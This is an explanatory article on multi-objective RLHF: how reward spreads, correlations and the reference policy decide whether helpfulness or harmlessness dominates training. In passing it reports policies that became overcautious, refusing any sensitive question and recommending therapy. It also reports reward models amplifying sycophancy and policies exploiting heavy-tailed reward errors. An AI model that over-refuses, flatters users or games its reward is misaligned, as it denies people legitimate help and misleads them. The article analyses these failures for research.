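# How the choice of reference policy shapes reward scaling in multi-objective RLHF

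## Several reward models, one policy, and the uses of a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict the comparisons and scores any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The language model is called a *policy*, and it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The scoring model is called a *reward model*, written r(x, y). Multi-objective RLHF uses several reward models, one for each quality the developer wants, and has to combine their scores into a single training signal. The scores have no common unit, so developers usually take one from a *reference policy*, a fixed or slowly changing policy against which they measure rewards or changes in the trained policy. Their choice of reference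 policy affects how much each objective counts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. The standard example is InstructGPT, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them, becoming the SFT policy. Next, labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns from the rankings. Finally, the SFT policy is trained by reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward. Developers now add many other steps, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but Lambert still treats RLHF as the main method for instilling preferences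 that are hard to write down as rules.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair of objectives in this research. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the two kinds of judgement separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

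Two objectives can conflict on a single pair of responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

A developer could still train one reward model on both kinds of data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared this option with specialised models by training 54 reward models on helpful, harmless or mixed data. On average, the mixed models got right 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialist got right. The specialists also had large weaknesses. On XSTest, a set of safety prompts, the harmless model picked the correct response 98.7%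 of the time when it was a refusal, but 5.8% of the time when it was an answer. These models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and size probably matters. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward models, at 52 billion parameters, learned both objectives from mixed data and depended much less on the proportions of each kind.

With a single reward model, the labelling instructions and the data mixture determine the balance between objectives. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, prioritised helpfulness during training, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Separate reward models make the balance explicit, because someone has to choose a weight for each.

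### What comparisons fix and what they leave open

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two to about 88%. Training makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs in which they preferred y_w to y_l.

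This formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add a number C(x) to every score for each prompt x, it cancels in the subtraction, even if it varies between prompts, so the altered model fits the data exactly as well as the original. Suppose a harmlessness model gives two answers to a tax question 3 and 1, and two answers to a question about medicines −40 and −42. We can't tell from these scores whether the medical answers are more harmful than the tax answers. The comparisons support only the conclusion that the first answer in each pair leads by two points.

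*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. To handle this ambiguity, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) suggests either imposing a normalisation or interpreting the reward model only through the comparisons it implies. With several reward models, each model has its own unknown offset for each prompt.

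The difference between two scores is better defined, since it is the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. But these odds measure agreement among labellers, so a small advantage that every labeller notices produces a larger difference than a serious one that labellers dispute. A two-point difference corresponds to 88% agreement for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but that doesn't make the two differences equally important. The fitted scale also depends on the training data. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models' scores were closer to zero than those of the specialist models, even on items that the mixed models ranked correctly. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward because earlier work had done so, and wrote that there was "no good reason" for the choice. They suspected that a heavier penalty on bad behaviour might work better.

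### The weighted sum and the policy that maximises it

The common way to combine K reward models is a weighted sum, R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y). Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the responses that π itself produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on text that π_ref would rarely produce. The coefficient β is the price of moving away. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, state the objective in this form, with weights that add up to one, and train a separate policy for each setting of the weights.

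The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, let

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective and, for that prompt, it becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The term with Z(x) does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the maximum. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. It disappears, though, from the ratio between two responses a and b:

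π_opt(a|x) / π_opt(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp(Σ w_k (r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)) / β).

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". Advice to evade tax is helpful but harmful, while advice to move to a low-tax country is harmless but useless to most people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the reference policy gives both answers equally often, that evasion scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness, and that β is 0.1. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the optimal policy recommends emigration e⁵, or about 148, times as often as evasion. If the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the two terms cancel and the optimal policy gives both answers equally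 often, as the reference policy does. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it recommends evasion about 148 times as often as emigration.

The weights therefore mean little unless we know how much the scores they multiply differ between responses. For a given weight, a reward that varies more across the reference policy's responses has more influence on the weighted sum.

The offsets, by contrast, again have no effect on the optimal policy, because adding C_k(x) to each reward multiplies the numerator of π_opt and Z(x) by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested it in training and found that subtracting a reference value from the helpfulness reward for each prompt, with no other change, left performance the same. This holds only when the rewards enter linearly.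 If a method takes the lowest of several rewards, compares a reward with a fixed threshold or transforms it nonlinearly, the offsets matter.

Since Z(x) can't be computed in practice, developers approach π_opt by sampling. A policy-gradient method draws responses from the current policy and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to a coefficient, which in the simplest case is the reward. A *baseline* is a number, independent of the response drawn, that the method subtracts from the reward. The *advantage* is the result, sometimes after rescaling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline multiplies the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. The subtraction also makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Rescaling, as in group normalisation,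 may change the average gradient.

### Five uses of a reference policy

The objective contains one reference policy, π_ref. A training run can also use a reference policy in other places, and "the reference model" does not always refer to the same use from paper to paper.

1. The starting point. Reinforcement learning begins from the reference policy's weights, so the first responses to receive a score are the ones that policy tends to write. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues fine-tuned their SFT policy on preferred responses from the helpfulness data alone, which presumably gave it a lean towards helpfulness before either reward model had scored anything.

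2. The KL anchor. This is π_ref in the formula, and in standard RLHF it stays frozen while the trained policy moves. It is usually the same model as the starting point, but the anchor can be so weak that only the starting point counts. Bai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 0.001, so that a divergence of 100 cost a tenth of a reward point, and thought they might not need the penalty at all.

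3. The source of normalisation statistics. A developer scores a batch of reference responses with each reward model and uses the means and standard deviations to put the rewards on a comparable scale. Ouyang and colleagues did a simple version with responses written by people: they shifted their reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0. A shift like that removes one constant for the whole model and leaves the differences in C(x) between prompts untouched.

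4. The source of per-prompt reference rewards. Here the comparison is with reference responses to the same prompt, which carry the same C(x), so subtracting their score removes it. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT policy and estimated a quantile of their scores. For harmlessness they could use variations on "I can't answer that", since a stock refusal is already good enough.

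5. The level from which thresholds are set. A rule such as "harmlessness must not fall below the SFT policy's average" needs a level to start from, and pairwise comparisons do not provide one. Extra labels are an alternative: the annotations in *Safe RLHF* mark each response as harmful or harmless in addition to ranking the pair.

One SFT model often fills all of these roles. In the experiments of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, it was the starting point, the anchor, the source of helpfulness reference rewards and the opponent in the evaluation, where a response won if it beat the median SFT response on both objectives. Reusing one model is convenient because the developer already has it, but it makes results hard to interpret. Swapping in a different SFT model changes the early samples, the anchor and the reference scores together, and these affect the balance between objectives in different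 ways. The anchor appears in the exact solution, while the starting point matters only because real training stops short of that solution. A per-prompt reference reward cancels out of a weighted sum, so it has an effect only when the method uses it non-linearly.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their trained policies responded to every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness scores had risen into the upper tail of the comparison data while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. They thought this happened because a plain refusal is easy to learn and earns a very good score on a hostile prompt. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

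That was a single reward model with no explicit weights to adjust. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used two reward models and tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9, but the weighted sum still usually lost on one objective or the other. Which of the two objectives will training mostly improve, given two reward models, a pair of weights and a reference policy?

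## How reward spread under the reference policy sets each objective's influence

To a first approximation, training mostly improves the objective with the larger product of weight and *within-prompt spread*. This spread is the standard deviation of a reward over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If harmlessness scores have five times the spread of helpfulness scores, harmlessness has about five times the influence at equal weights. Correlation between the rewards complicates this and can make one of them fall. Both results follow from the formula for the optimal policy, though real training departs from that formula in several ways.

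### Which changes to the rewards matter

The rewards enter π_opt only through the exponent Σ w_k r_k(x, y) / β. Adding a per-prompt offset to a reward does not change the policy. Multiplying r_k by 10 has the same effect as multiplying w_k by 10, and multiplying all the weights by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with β = 0.1 therefore define the same policy as weights of 5 and 5 with β = 1. Making the weights sum to one is only a convention, because β can absorb any common factor.

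So a developer can change the balance between objectives without changing the weights. If a retrained harmlessness model ranks every response as before but spreads its scores twice as widely, its effective weight has doubled. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a practical case where the total reward combines rubric items scored 0 or 1 with a reward model's unbounded scores. If these are added directly, the rewards with larger numerical ranges dominate smaller but critical ones. Range is only a rough guide to influence, though, because a reward that can run from −10 to 10 has no influence on a prompt where every likely response scores 7.

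### From covariance to standardised gain

Write t for 1/β. At t = 0 the KL penalty is infinitely heavy and π_opt equals π_ref. For larger t, the average of r_k on a given prompt is

E_t[r_k] = E_ref[r_k · e^(tR)] / E_ref[e^(tR)].

Differentiating with respect to t gives E_t[r_k R] − E_t[r_k] E_t[R], which is the covariance of r_k and R under the policy at that value of t. At t = 0 that policy is the reference policy. So as long as β is large,

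E[r_k] − E_ref[r_k] ≈ Cov_ref(r_k, R) / β.

An objective improves if the responses with a high weighted sum also tend to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any bounded feature of a response, such as whether it agrees with a user's mistake. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves a version for a single update step, using the current policy instead of the reference policy.

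Write σ_k for the within-prompt spread of r_k and ρ_kj for the correlation between r_k and r_j, both under the reference policy. Because R is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

Cov_ref(r_k, R) = w_k σ_k² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j ρ_kj σ_k σ_j.

The term w_k σ_k² comes from the objective's own reward. The rest comes from the other rewards, and it can be negative.

To compare objectives, we divide each gain by σ_k. The *standardised gain* is how far training raises a reward, in units of its within-prompt spread under the reference policy, and it is approximately

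(w_k σ_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j σ_j ρ_kj) / β.

Weights and spreads now appear only as products, w_k σ_k.

We can also replace β by the distance the policy has moved. Close to the reference policy, the KL divergence is about σ_R² / (2β²), where σ_R is the spread of the weighted sum, so σ_R / β is about √(2·KL). This gives

standardised gain of r_k ≈ Corr_ref(r_k, R) · √(2·KL).

If the rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, the formula is exact at any distance. Multiplying a Gaussian density by e^(tR) moves the mean of each r_k by t · Cov_ref(r_k, R) and leaves all the variances and correlations unchanged. The KL divergence is exactly t²σ_R² / 2. With many prompts, the formula holds if we average the variances, covariances and KL over prompts before combining them.

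Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if a reward has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's under the reference policy, no policy at a given KL can raise its mean by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ is a scale that equals the standard deviation in the Gaussian case. For Gaussian rewards, objective k therefore receives a fraction of its maximum gain equal to the correlation between r_k and the weighted sum.

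Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, remove the Gaussian assumption. They give the exact gain in any reward after optimal training on any other. With the weighted sum as the training reward, the gain in r_k is

Cov_ref(r_k, e^(R/β) / E_ref[e^(R/β)]).

They present their result as refuting the older belief that reward grows with √KL, because the gain in the training reward is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For Gaussian rewards these two divergences are equal and the gain is again σ_R√(2·KL), so the old rule holds as a special case. Because the covariance involves only reference responses, a developer could sample them, score them with every reward model and estimate the gain in each objective before training. In their experiments with a single reward, fewer than a thousand responses per prompt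 were typically enough, although a small β required more.

### Two rewards with spreads of 1 and 5

Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards are uncorrelated and Gaussian, with equal weights and spreads of 1 and 5. The spread of r_help + r_harm is √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.10. The sum therefore has a correlation of 1/5.10 = 0.196 with helpfulness and 5/5.10 = 0.981 with harmlessness.

When training reaches a KL of 2 nats, √(2·KL) is 2. Picking the best of about 19 reference responses gives the same KL, by Mroueh's formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Helpfulness gains 0.39 standard deviations and harmlessness gains 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. The gap is wider in raw points, with gains of 0.39 for helpfulness and 9.8 for harmlessness.

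The developer set equal weights but got standardised gains in a ratio of one to five. This is *dominance*: one objective takes a larger share of the standardised gain than its intended weight implies. The developer could even out the gains by giving helpfulness five times the weight of harmlessness, and each would then gain 1.41 standard deviations. Compared with equal weights, the gain in harmlessness falls by 0.55 and the gain in helpfulness rises by 1.02, because the squares of the two correlations add up to one when the rewards are uncorrelated.

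The table repeats the calculation with other correlations between the rewards, still at 2 nats.

| Correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness | Gains at equal weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Gains with five times the weight on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | +1.26, +1.98 | +1.73, +1.73 |
| 0 | +0.39, +1.96 | +1.41, +1.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.65, +1.96 | +1.00, +1.00 |

At equal weights, harmlessness gains almost the same amount however the two objectives are correlated, while the change in helpfulness depends almost entirely on whether the objectives agree.

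### Rewards that only record pass or fail

Many rewards take two values, for instance 1 if an answer is correct or follows the requested format and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy passes with probability p on a prompt, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). The spread is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.22 at 95%, and 0.10 at 99%. An objective that the reference policy almost always meets therefore has little influence on training. Shapira and colleagues find the same factor p(1 − p) in their formula for sycophancy, so training hardly changes a model that already corrects a mistake almost every time, even if the reward model favours agreement.

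At equal weights, a safety check with a 95% pass rate under the reference policy has less than half the influence of a style check with a 50% pass rate. This is often harmless, because there is little left to improve on the safety check. It matters more if the developer cares most about the last few failures, as with dangerous medical advice.

An average pass rate can also be a misleading guide to a reward's influence. If the reference policy passes half the time on every prompt, the within-prompt spread is 0.50. If it always passes on half the prompts and always fails on the rest, the average is still 50%, but the spread is zero on every prompt and the reward has no influence.

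### How one objective can fall

With two rewards that have correlation ρ and positive weights, helpfulness falls if w_help σ_help + ρ w_harm σ_harm is negative. If the weights are equal, σ_help is 1 and σ_harm is 5, this happens when ρ is below −0.2. Even a mild conflict can therefore outweigh helpfulness's own contribution when the other reward has a much larger spread.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that their helpfulness and harmlessness rewards were negatively correlated in the initial policy. For the tax prompt, the correlation is −1 because there are only two answers and each is better on one objective. Training at equal weights favours the harmless answer, so helpfulness drops. Lu and Jiang analyse the same two-answer situation over repeated updates. The log odds of the answer with the higher reward sum rise by a constant amount at each step, so the objective on which that answer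 is worse declines steadily towards its value for that answer.

The weighted covariances w_k Cov_ref(r_k, R) sum to the variance of R, so at least one objective must rise. With two rewards, equal products w_k σ_k ensure that neither falls, but this is not guaranteed with three. Suppose three Gaussian rewards have equal weights and spreads. Helpfulness and clarity have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with brevity. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, helpfulness and clarity each gain 1.62 standard deviations and brevity loses 0.27. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, warn that combined rewards can serve a minority objective badly if it conflicts with several similar ones, as brevity does here.

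### Ways to measure dominance

The simplest measure of an objective's influence is its share, w_k σ_k / Σ w_j σ_j. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use this share as the weight on each standardised reward, calculating the spreads from the current policy's responses. They argue that a reward with higher variance carries a stronger learning signal and should count for more. Other researchers treat variance as a nuisance to remove. Both can be right, since a large spread may mean that a reward model separates good responses from bad ones, or only that its scores are on a large scale. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses variance to measure separation but notes that multiplying a reward by c multiplies its variance by c², which is why its experiments normalise the rewards first. In *DVAO* all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the argument that higher variance means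 a stronger signal is more plausible there than for reward models with arbitrary scales.

*SAW* (2026) instead uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rescaling a reward doesn't change this coefficient, but adding a constant does. A reward with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 4 has a coefficient of 0.5. Adding 16 to every score lowers it to 0.1 without changing training. The measure makes sense for rewards with a meaningful zero, such as the fraction of tests passed, but not for reward models trained on comparisons.

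Neither measure accounts for correlation between rewards, which can contribute much of the variance of their sum. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy and for properties such as format and length. The secondary rewards were zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, so the rewards were correlated largely by design. Even after every reward was rescaled to the same spread, covariances between rewards made up 34% of the variance of the sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

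Each reward's covariance with the weighted sum includes its covariance with the other rewards. Suppose two rewards each have a spread of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their covariances with the sum are 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.88 and 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.72. The standardised gains therefore split 55 to 45, even though the weights are 70 to 30.

Whether that counts as a distortion depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If they are exchange rates, so that a point of one reward is worth 7/3 points of the other, then the plain weighted sum is correct however unequal the gains, provided the reward units are meaningful. A developer might instead want the gains themselves to split 70 to 30, which is the standard in the definition of dominance. Olaleye and colleagues prefer to apply the weights to versions of the rewards with the shared variation removed.

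This last aim can require a negative weight. In the example, a 70-to-30 split would need weights of about 0.81 and −0.19, because the lighter reward already benefits so much from its correlation with the heavier one that training would have to penalise it. Removing the shared variation can also produce negative weights. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' runs, on mathematics problems with almost identical rewards for accuracy and format, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. So for strongly correlated rewards, it seems better to accept an unequal split than to correct it fully.

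### Where the approximation breaks down

**Heavy tails.** The covariance with R reflects typical responses, but a small β puts exponentially more weight on rare ones with very high scores. Suppose 10% of reference responses flatter the user. Of these, 90% score −1 and 10% score 8, while all other responses score 0. Flattering responses average −0.1, so very weak training makes flattery less common. But at β = 1, responses that score 8 become about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely relative to those that score 0, and 97% of the optimal policy's responses flatter the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. Mroueh's ceiling also rises for somewhat heavier tails, by an extra term proportional to KL.

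In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the worst case, in which a reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty, yet are no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for current practice but doesn't rule out the milder reversal above.

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the linear formula eventually overstates the gain. For independent pass/fail rewards, training multiplies the odds of passing by exactly e^(w/β). If w/β is 1, a pass rate of 50% rises to 73%, 95% rises to 98.1%, and 5% rises to 12.5%. The spreads at 5% and 95% are the same, so the linear formula predicts the same gain for both, about 4.8 percentage points. The actual gains are 7.5 points from 5% and 3.1 points from 95%, so an objective near its upper bound has even less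 influence than its spread suggests.

The gain depends on the current policy's covariance, which starts at the reference policy's value but can change as KL grows. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues examined policies trained to a KL of about 14. At that KL, the Gaussian formula puts the weighted sum 5.3 standard deviations above its reference average, a level that fewer than one in ten million reference responses would reach. A few thousand samples are too few to estimate correlations in that region. Consistent with this, the responses they selected as the best of 191 from the initial policy still showed the anti-correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the policies trained with reinforcement learning had quite different reward distributions.

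As β approaches zero, spread stops mattering. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the policy then concentrates on the responses with the highest weighted sum of rewards, so each objective takes whatever value it has on those responses.

Training may not get close to π_opt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, with the theoretical limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. At every KL they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, while picking the best of N responses came close to it. The formulas also leave out how easily a model learns a behaviour. According to *GDPO* (2026), a model often concentrates on an objective that is much easier than the others, whatever the weights.

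### Experimental tests

The most direct test of spread comes from speech synthesis. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) trains a text-to-speech model on several rewards, including one for sound quality and one for similarity to the target speaker. The similarity reward had the smaller standard deviation of the two. When the rewards were added without dividing each by its standard deviation, sound quality improved much faster than in the comparison run and speaker similarity improved more slowly, as predicted. However, the comparison run assigned rewards to prompts at random instead of adding them, so scaling was not the only difference.

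Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of the covariance with a single reward. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. They then sampled N responses from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the rest. This is good evidence for the direction of change, especially because the initial scores came from another model's responses, but it does not establish how large the change is.

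Lu and Jiang's results with several rewards are more mixed. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the weighted sum of the rewards on 42% of the training prompts, by far the largest share of the three, and it fell by 0.04 over training while constraint following rose by 0.19. But its average covariance was slightly positive, which predicts a tiny rise, and the fall was barely larger than the variation between runs.

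On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy almost never had a negative covariance with the sum, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 as the answers became clearer and more concise. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, so most of the drop came from combining the objectives. In a summarisation task, only 1.9% of prompts had a negative covariance, but coverage of the source text fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the covariance describing a single update.

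They measured it throughout training, under the current policy at each step, so a covariance measured once under the reference policy would presumably miss these declines too. None of the three studies compared standardised gains with the Gaussian formula's predictions. For now, the formula is most useful for spotting a large imbalance, such as spreads of 1 and 5, before training starts. It is much less reliable for forecasting where a long run will end.

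## The KL anchor: which policy the model is held to, and how tightly

The reward spreads and correlations that determine which objective dominates depend on the reference policy as well as on the rewards. Changing the KL anchor therefore changes the balance between objectives, even if the reward models and weights stay the same. The exact solution multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by exp(R/β), so a response that is rare under the anchor needs a large reward to become common under the trained policy.

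### The same rewards with two different anchors

Suppose a hostile prompt has two possible responses, a refusal and a full answer. If the weighted harmlessness reward is 2β higher for the refusal and the other rewards are the same for both, the optimal policy multiplies the anchor's odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4. An anchor that refuses 2% of the time then gives a trained policy that refuses 13% of the time, while one that refuses 50% of the time gives a policy that refuses 88% of the time. Getting from 2% to 88% would require a harmlessness gap of 5.9β, almost three times as large.

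This difference barely shows in the standardised gain. The standard deviation of refusal is 0.14 under the first anchor and 0.50 under the second, so harmlessness gains about 0.79 standard deviations in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The anchor sets both the starting level and the standard deviation used to measure the gain, and that standard deviation is small when the behaviour is rare. A developer who looked only at standardised gains would rate the two runs about equally, although the first model still answers the hostile prompt 87% of the time.

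SFT policies trained mainly on helpfulness data, like the one Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used, probably resemble the first anchor. The KL penalty then works against the harmlessness reward and in favor of the helpfulness reward. Sampling makes this worse if training also starts from the same policy. At a refusal rate of 2%, a batch of 16 responses contains no refusal 72% of the time, so training has no refusal to reinforce.

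Raising the weight on harmlessness would help, but it applies to every prompt and could bring back the exaggerated caution that Bai and colleagues saw. Adding refusals of hostile prompts to the SFT data is more targeted, as long as the model learns which prompts call for them. An anchor that refused half of all requests would be a poor choice, because on an innocent prompt where answering scores 2β higher on helpfulness than refusing, the trained policy would still refuse 12% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an anchor that refuses 2%.

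We can express the anchor's effect in the same units as the rewards. For any two anchors π_A and π_B,

π_B(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) = π_A(y|x) · exp([R(x, y) + β log(π_B(y|x)/π_A(y|x))]/β).

So switching from π_A to π_B is equivalent to keeping π_A and adding an extra reward, β log(π_B/π_A), which trades off against the other rewards even though nobody chooses a weight for it. In the example, moving from the 2% anchor to the 50% anchor adds 3.9β in favour of refusing, which is more than the harmlessness reward contributes.

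The anchor term is proportional to β, so the anchor matters less as the KL penalty weakens. The table shows how often the optimal policy refuses as β decreases and the reward difference stays the same.

| KL coefficient | Anchor refuses 2% | Anchor refuses 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | 13% | 88% |
| β/2 | 53% | 98% |
| β/3 | 89% | 99.8% |

A weak penalty also commits the policy more firmly to one set of reward weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that, when two sets of weights favour different responses, a policy trained on the first with a small enough β does worse on the second than a system that picks among responses afterwards. *MPO* (2025) reports a related result from combining policies trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The best mixing weights were further apart when the KL constraint had been loose, possibly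 because each policy had changed more.

### Anchoring to a stronger model

The clearest experiments on the choice of anchor use Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so the anchor, π_ref, is part of the loss.

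Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on 64,000 comparisons. As the anchor for each, they tried the SFT model itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with one of its own, and a correction removes GPT-4's bias towards longer responses. Each score is the best from several values of β.

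| Model being trained | Before DPO | Anchored to itself | Anchored to Mistral Instruct | Anchored to Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger anchor helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Llama 3 is by far the stronger of the two outside anchors, yet it was the worst choice for the Mistral model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the anchor and the model in training have to be similar, but they had no way to measure similarity and called for more work on it.

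The best β also depended on the anchor. It was 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own anchor, and 1 with the stronger anchor from the same family. With a penalty that tight, part of the improvement may come from imitating the anchor, since the Mistral model ended at 20.25 and its anchor scores 20.55. When the models were their own anchors, the useful range of β was narrow. Tulu 2 scored 10.46 at 0.02, fell below its original score at 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005.

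All this training used a single preference signal. The results show that the choice of anchor can matter as much as β for overall quality, but they don't directly show which of several objectives benefits. The extra-reward formula suggests that this depends on where the two anchors differ. For example, anchoring to a stronger model that also refuses more would change both helpfulness and harmlessness.

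### Several anchors at once

A developer might have one policy that is good at helping and another that is good at refusing, and want to stay close to both. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted average of KL divergences, β Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i), with the α_i adding up to one. This is the usual direction of the divergence, known as *reverse KL*. Written out, the average is

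Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = E_π[log π(y|x) − Σ α_i log π_i(y|x)].

The second term is the logarithm of the product of the π_i(y|x), each raised to the power α_i. Up to a constant, the penalty is therefore an ordinary KL divergence from a single anchor, the weighted geometric mean of the reference policies rescaled to add up to one. The optimal policy is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^α₁ · … · π_m(y|x)^α_m · exp(R(x, y)/β).

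A geometric mean is pulled toward its smallest factor more than an ordinary average is. With equal shares, anchors that refuse 2% and 50% of the time combine into one that refuses 12.5% of the time, although their ordinary average is 26%. The reward of 2β then raises the trained policy's refusal rate to 51%. If the first anchor refused only once in a million times and the second still refused half the time, the combined anchor would refuse about once in a thousand. If any anchor gives a response zero probability, the combined anchor does too. Language models seldom give a text a probability of exactly zero, but one anchor can still nearly rule out a response by giving it a very low probability.

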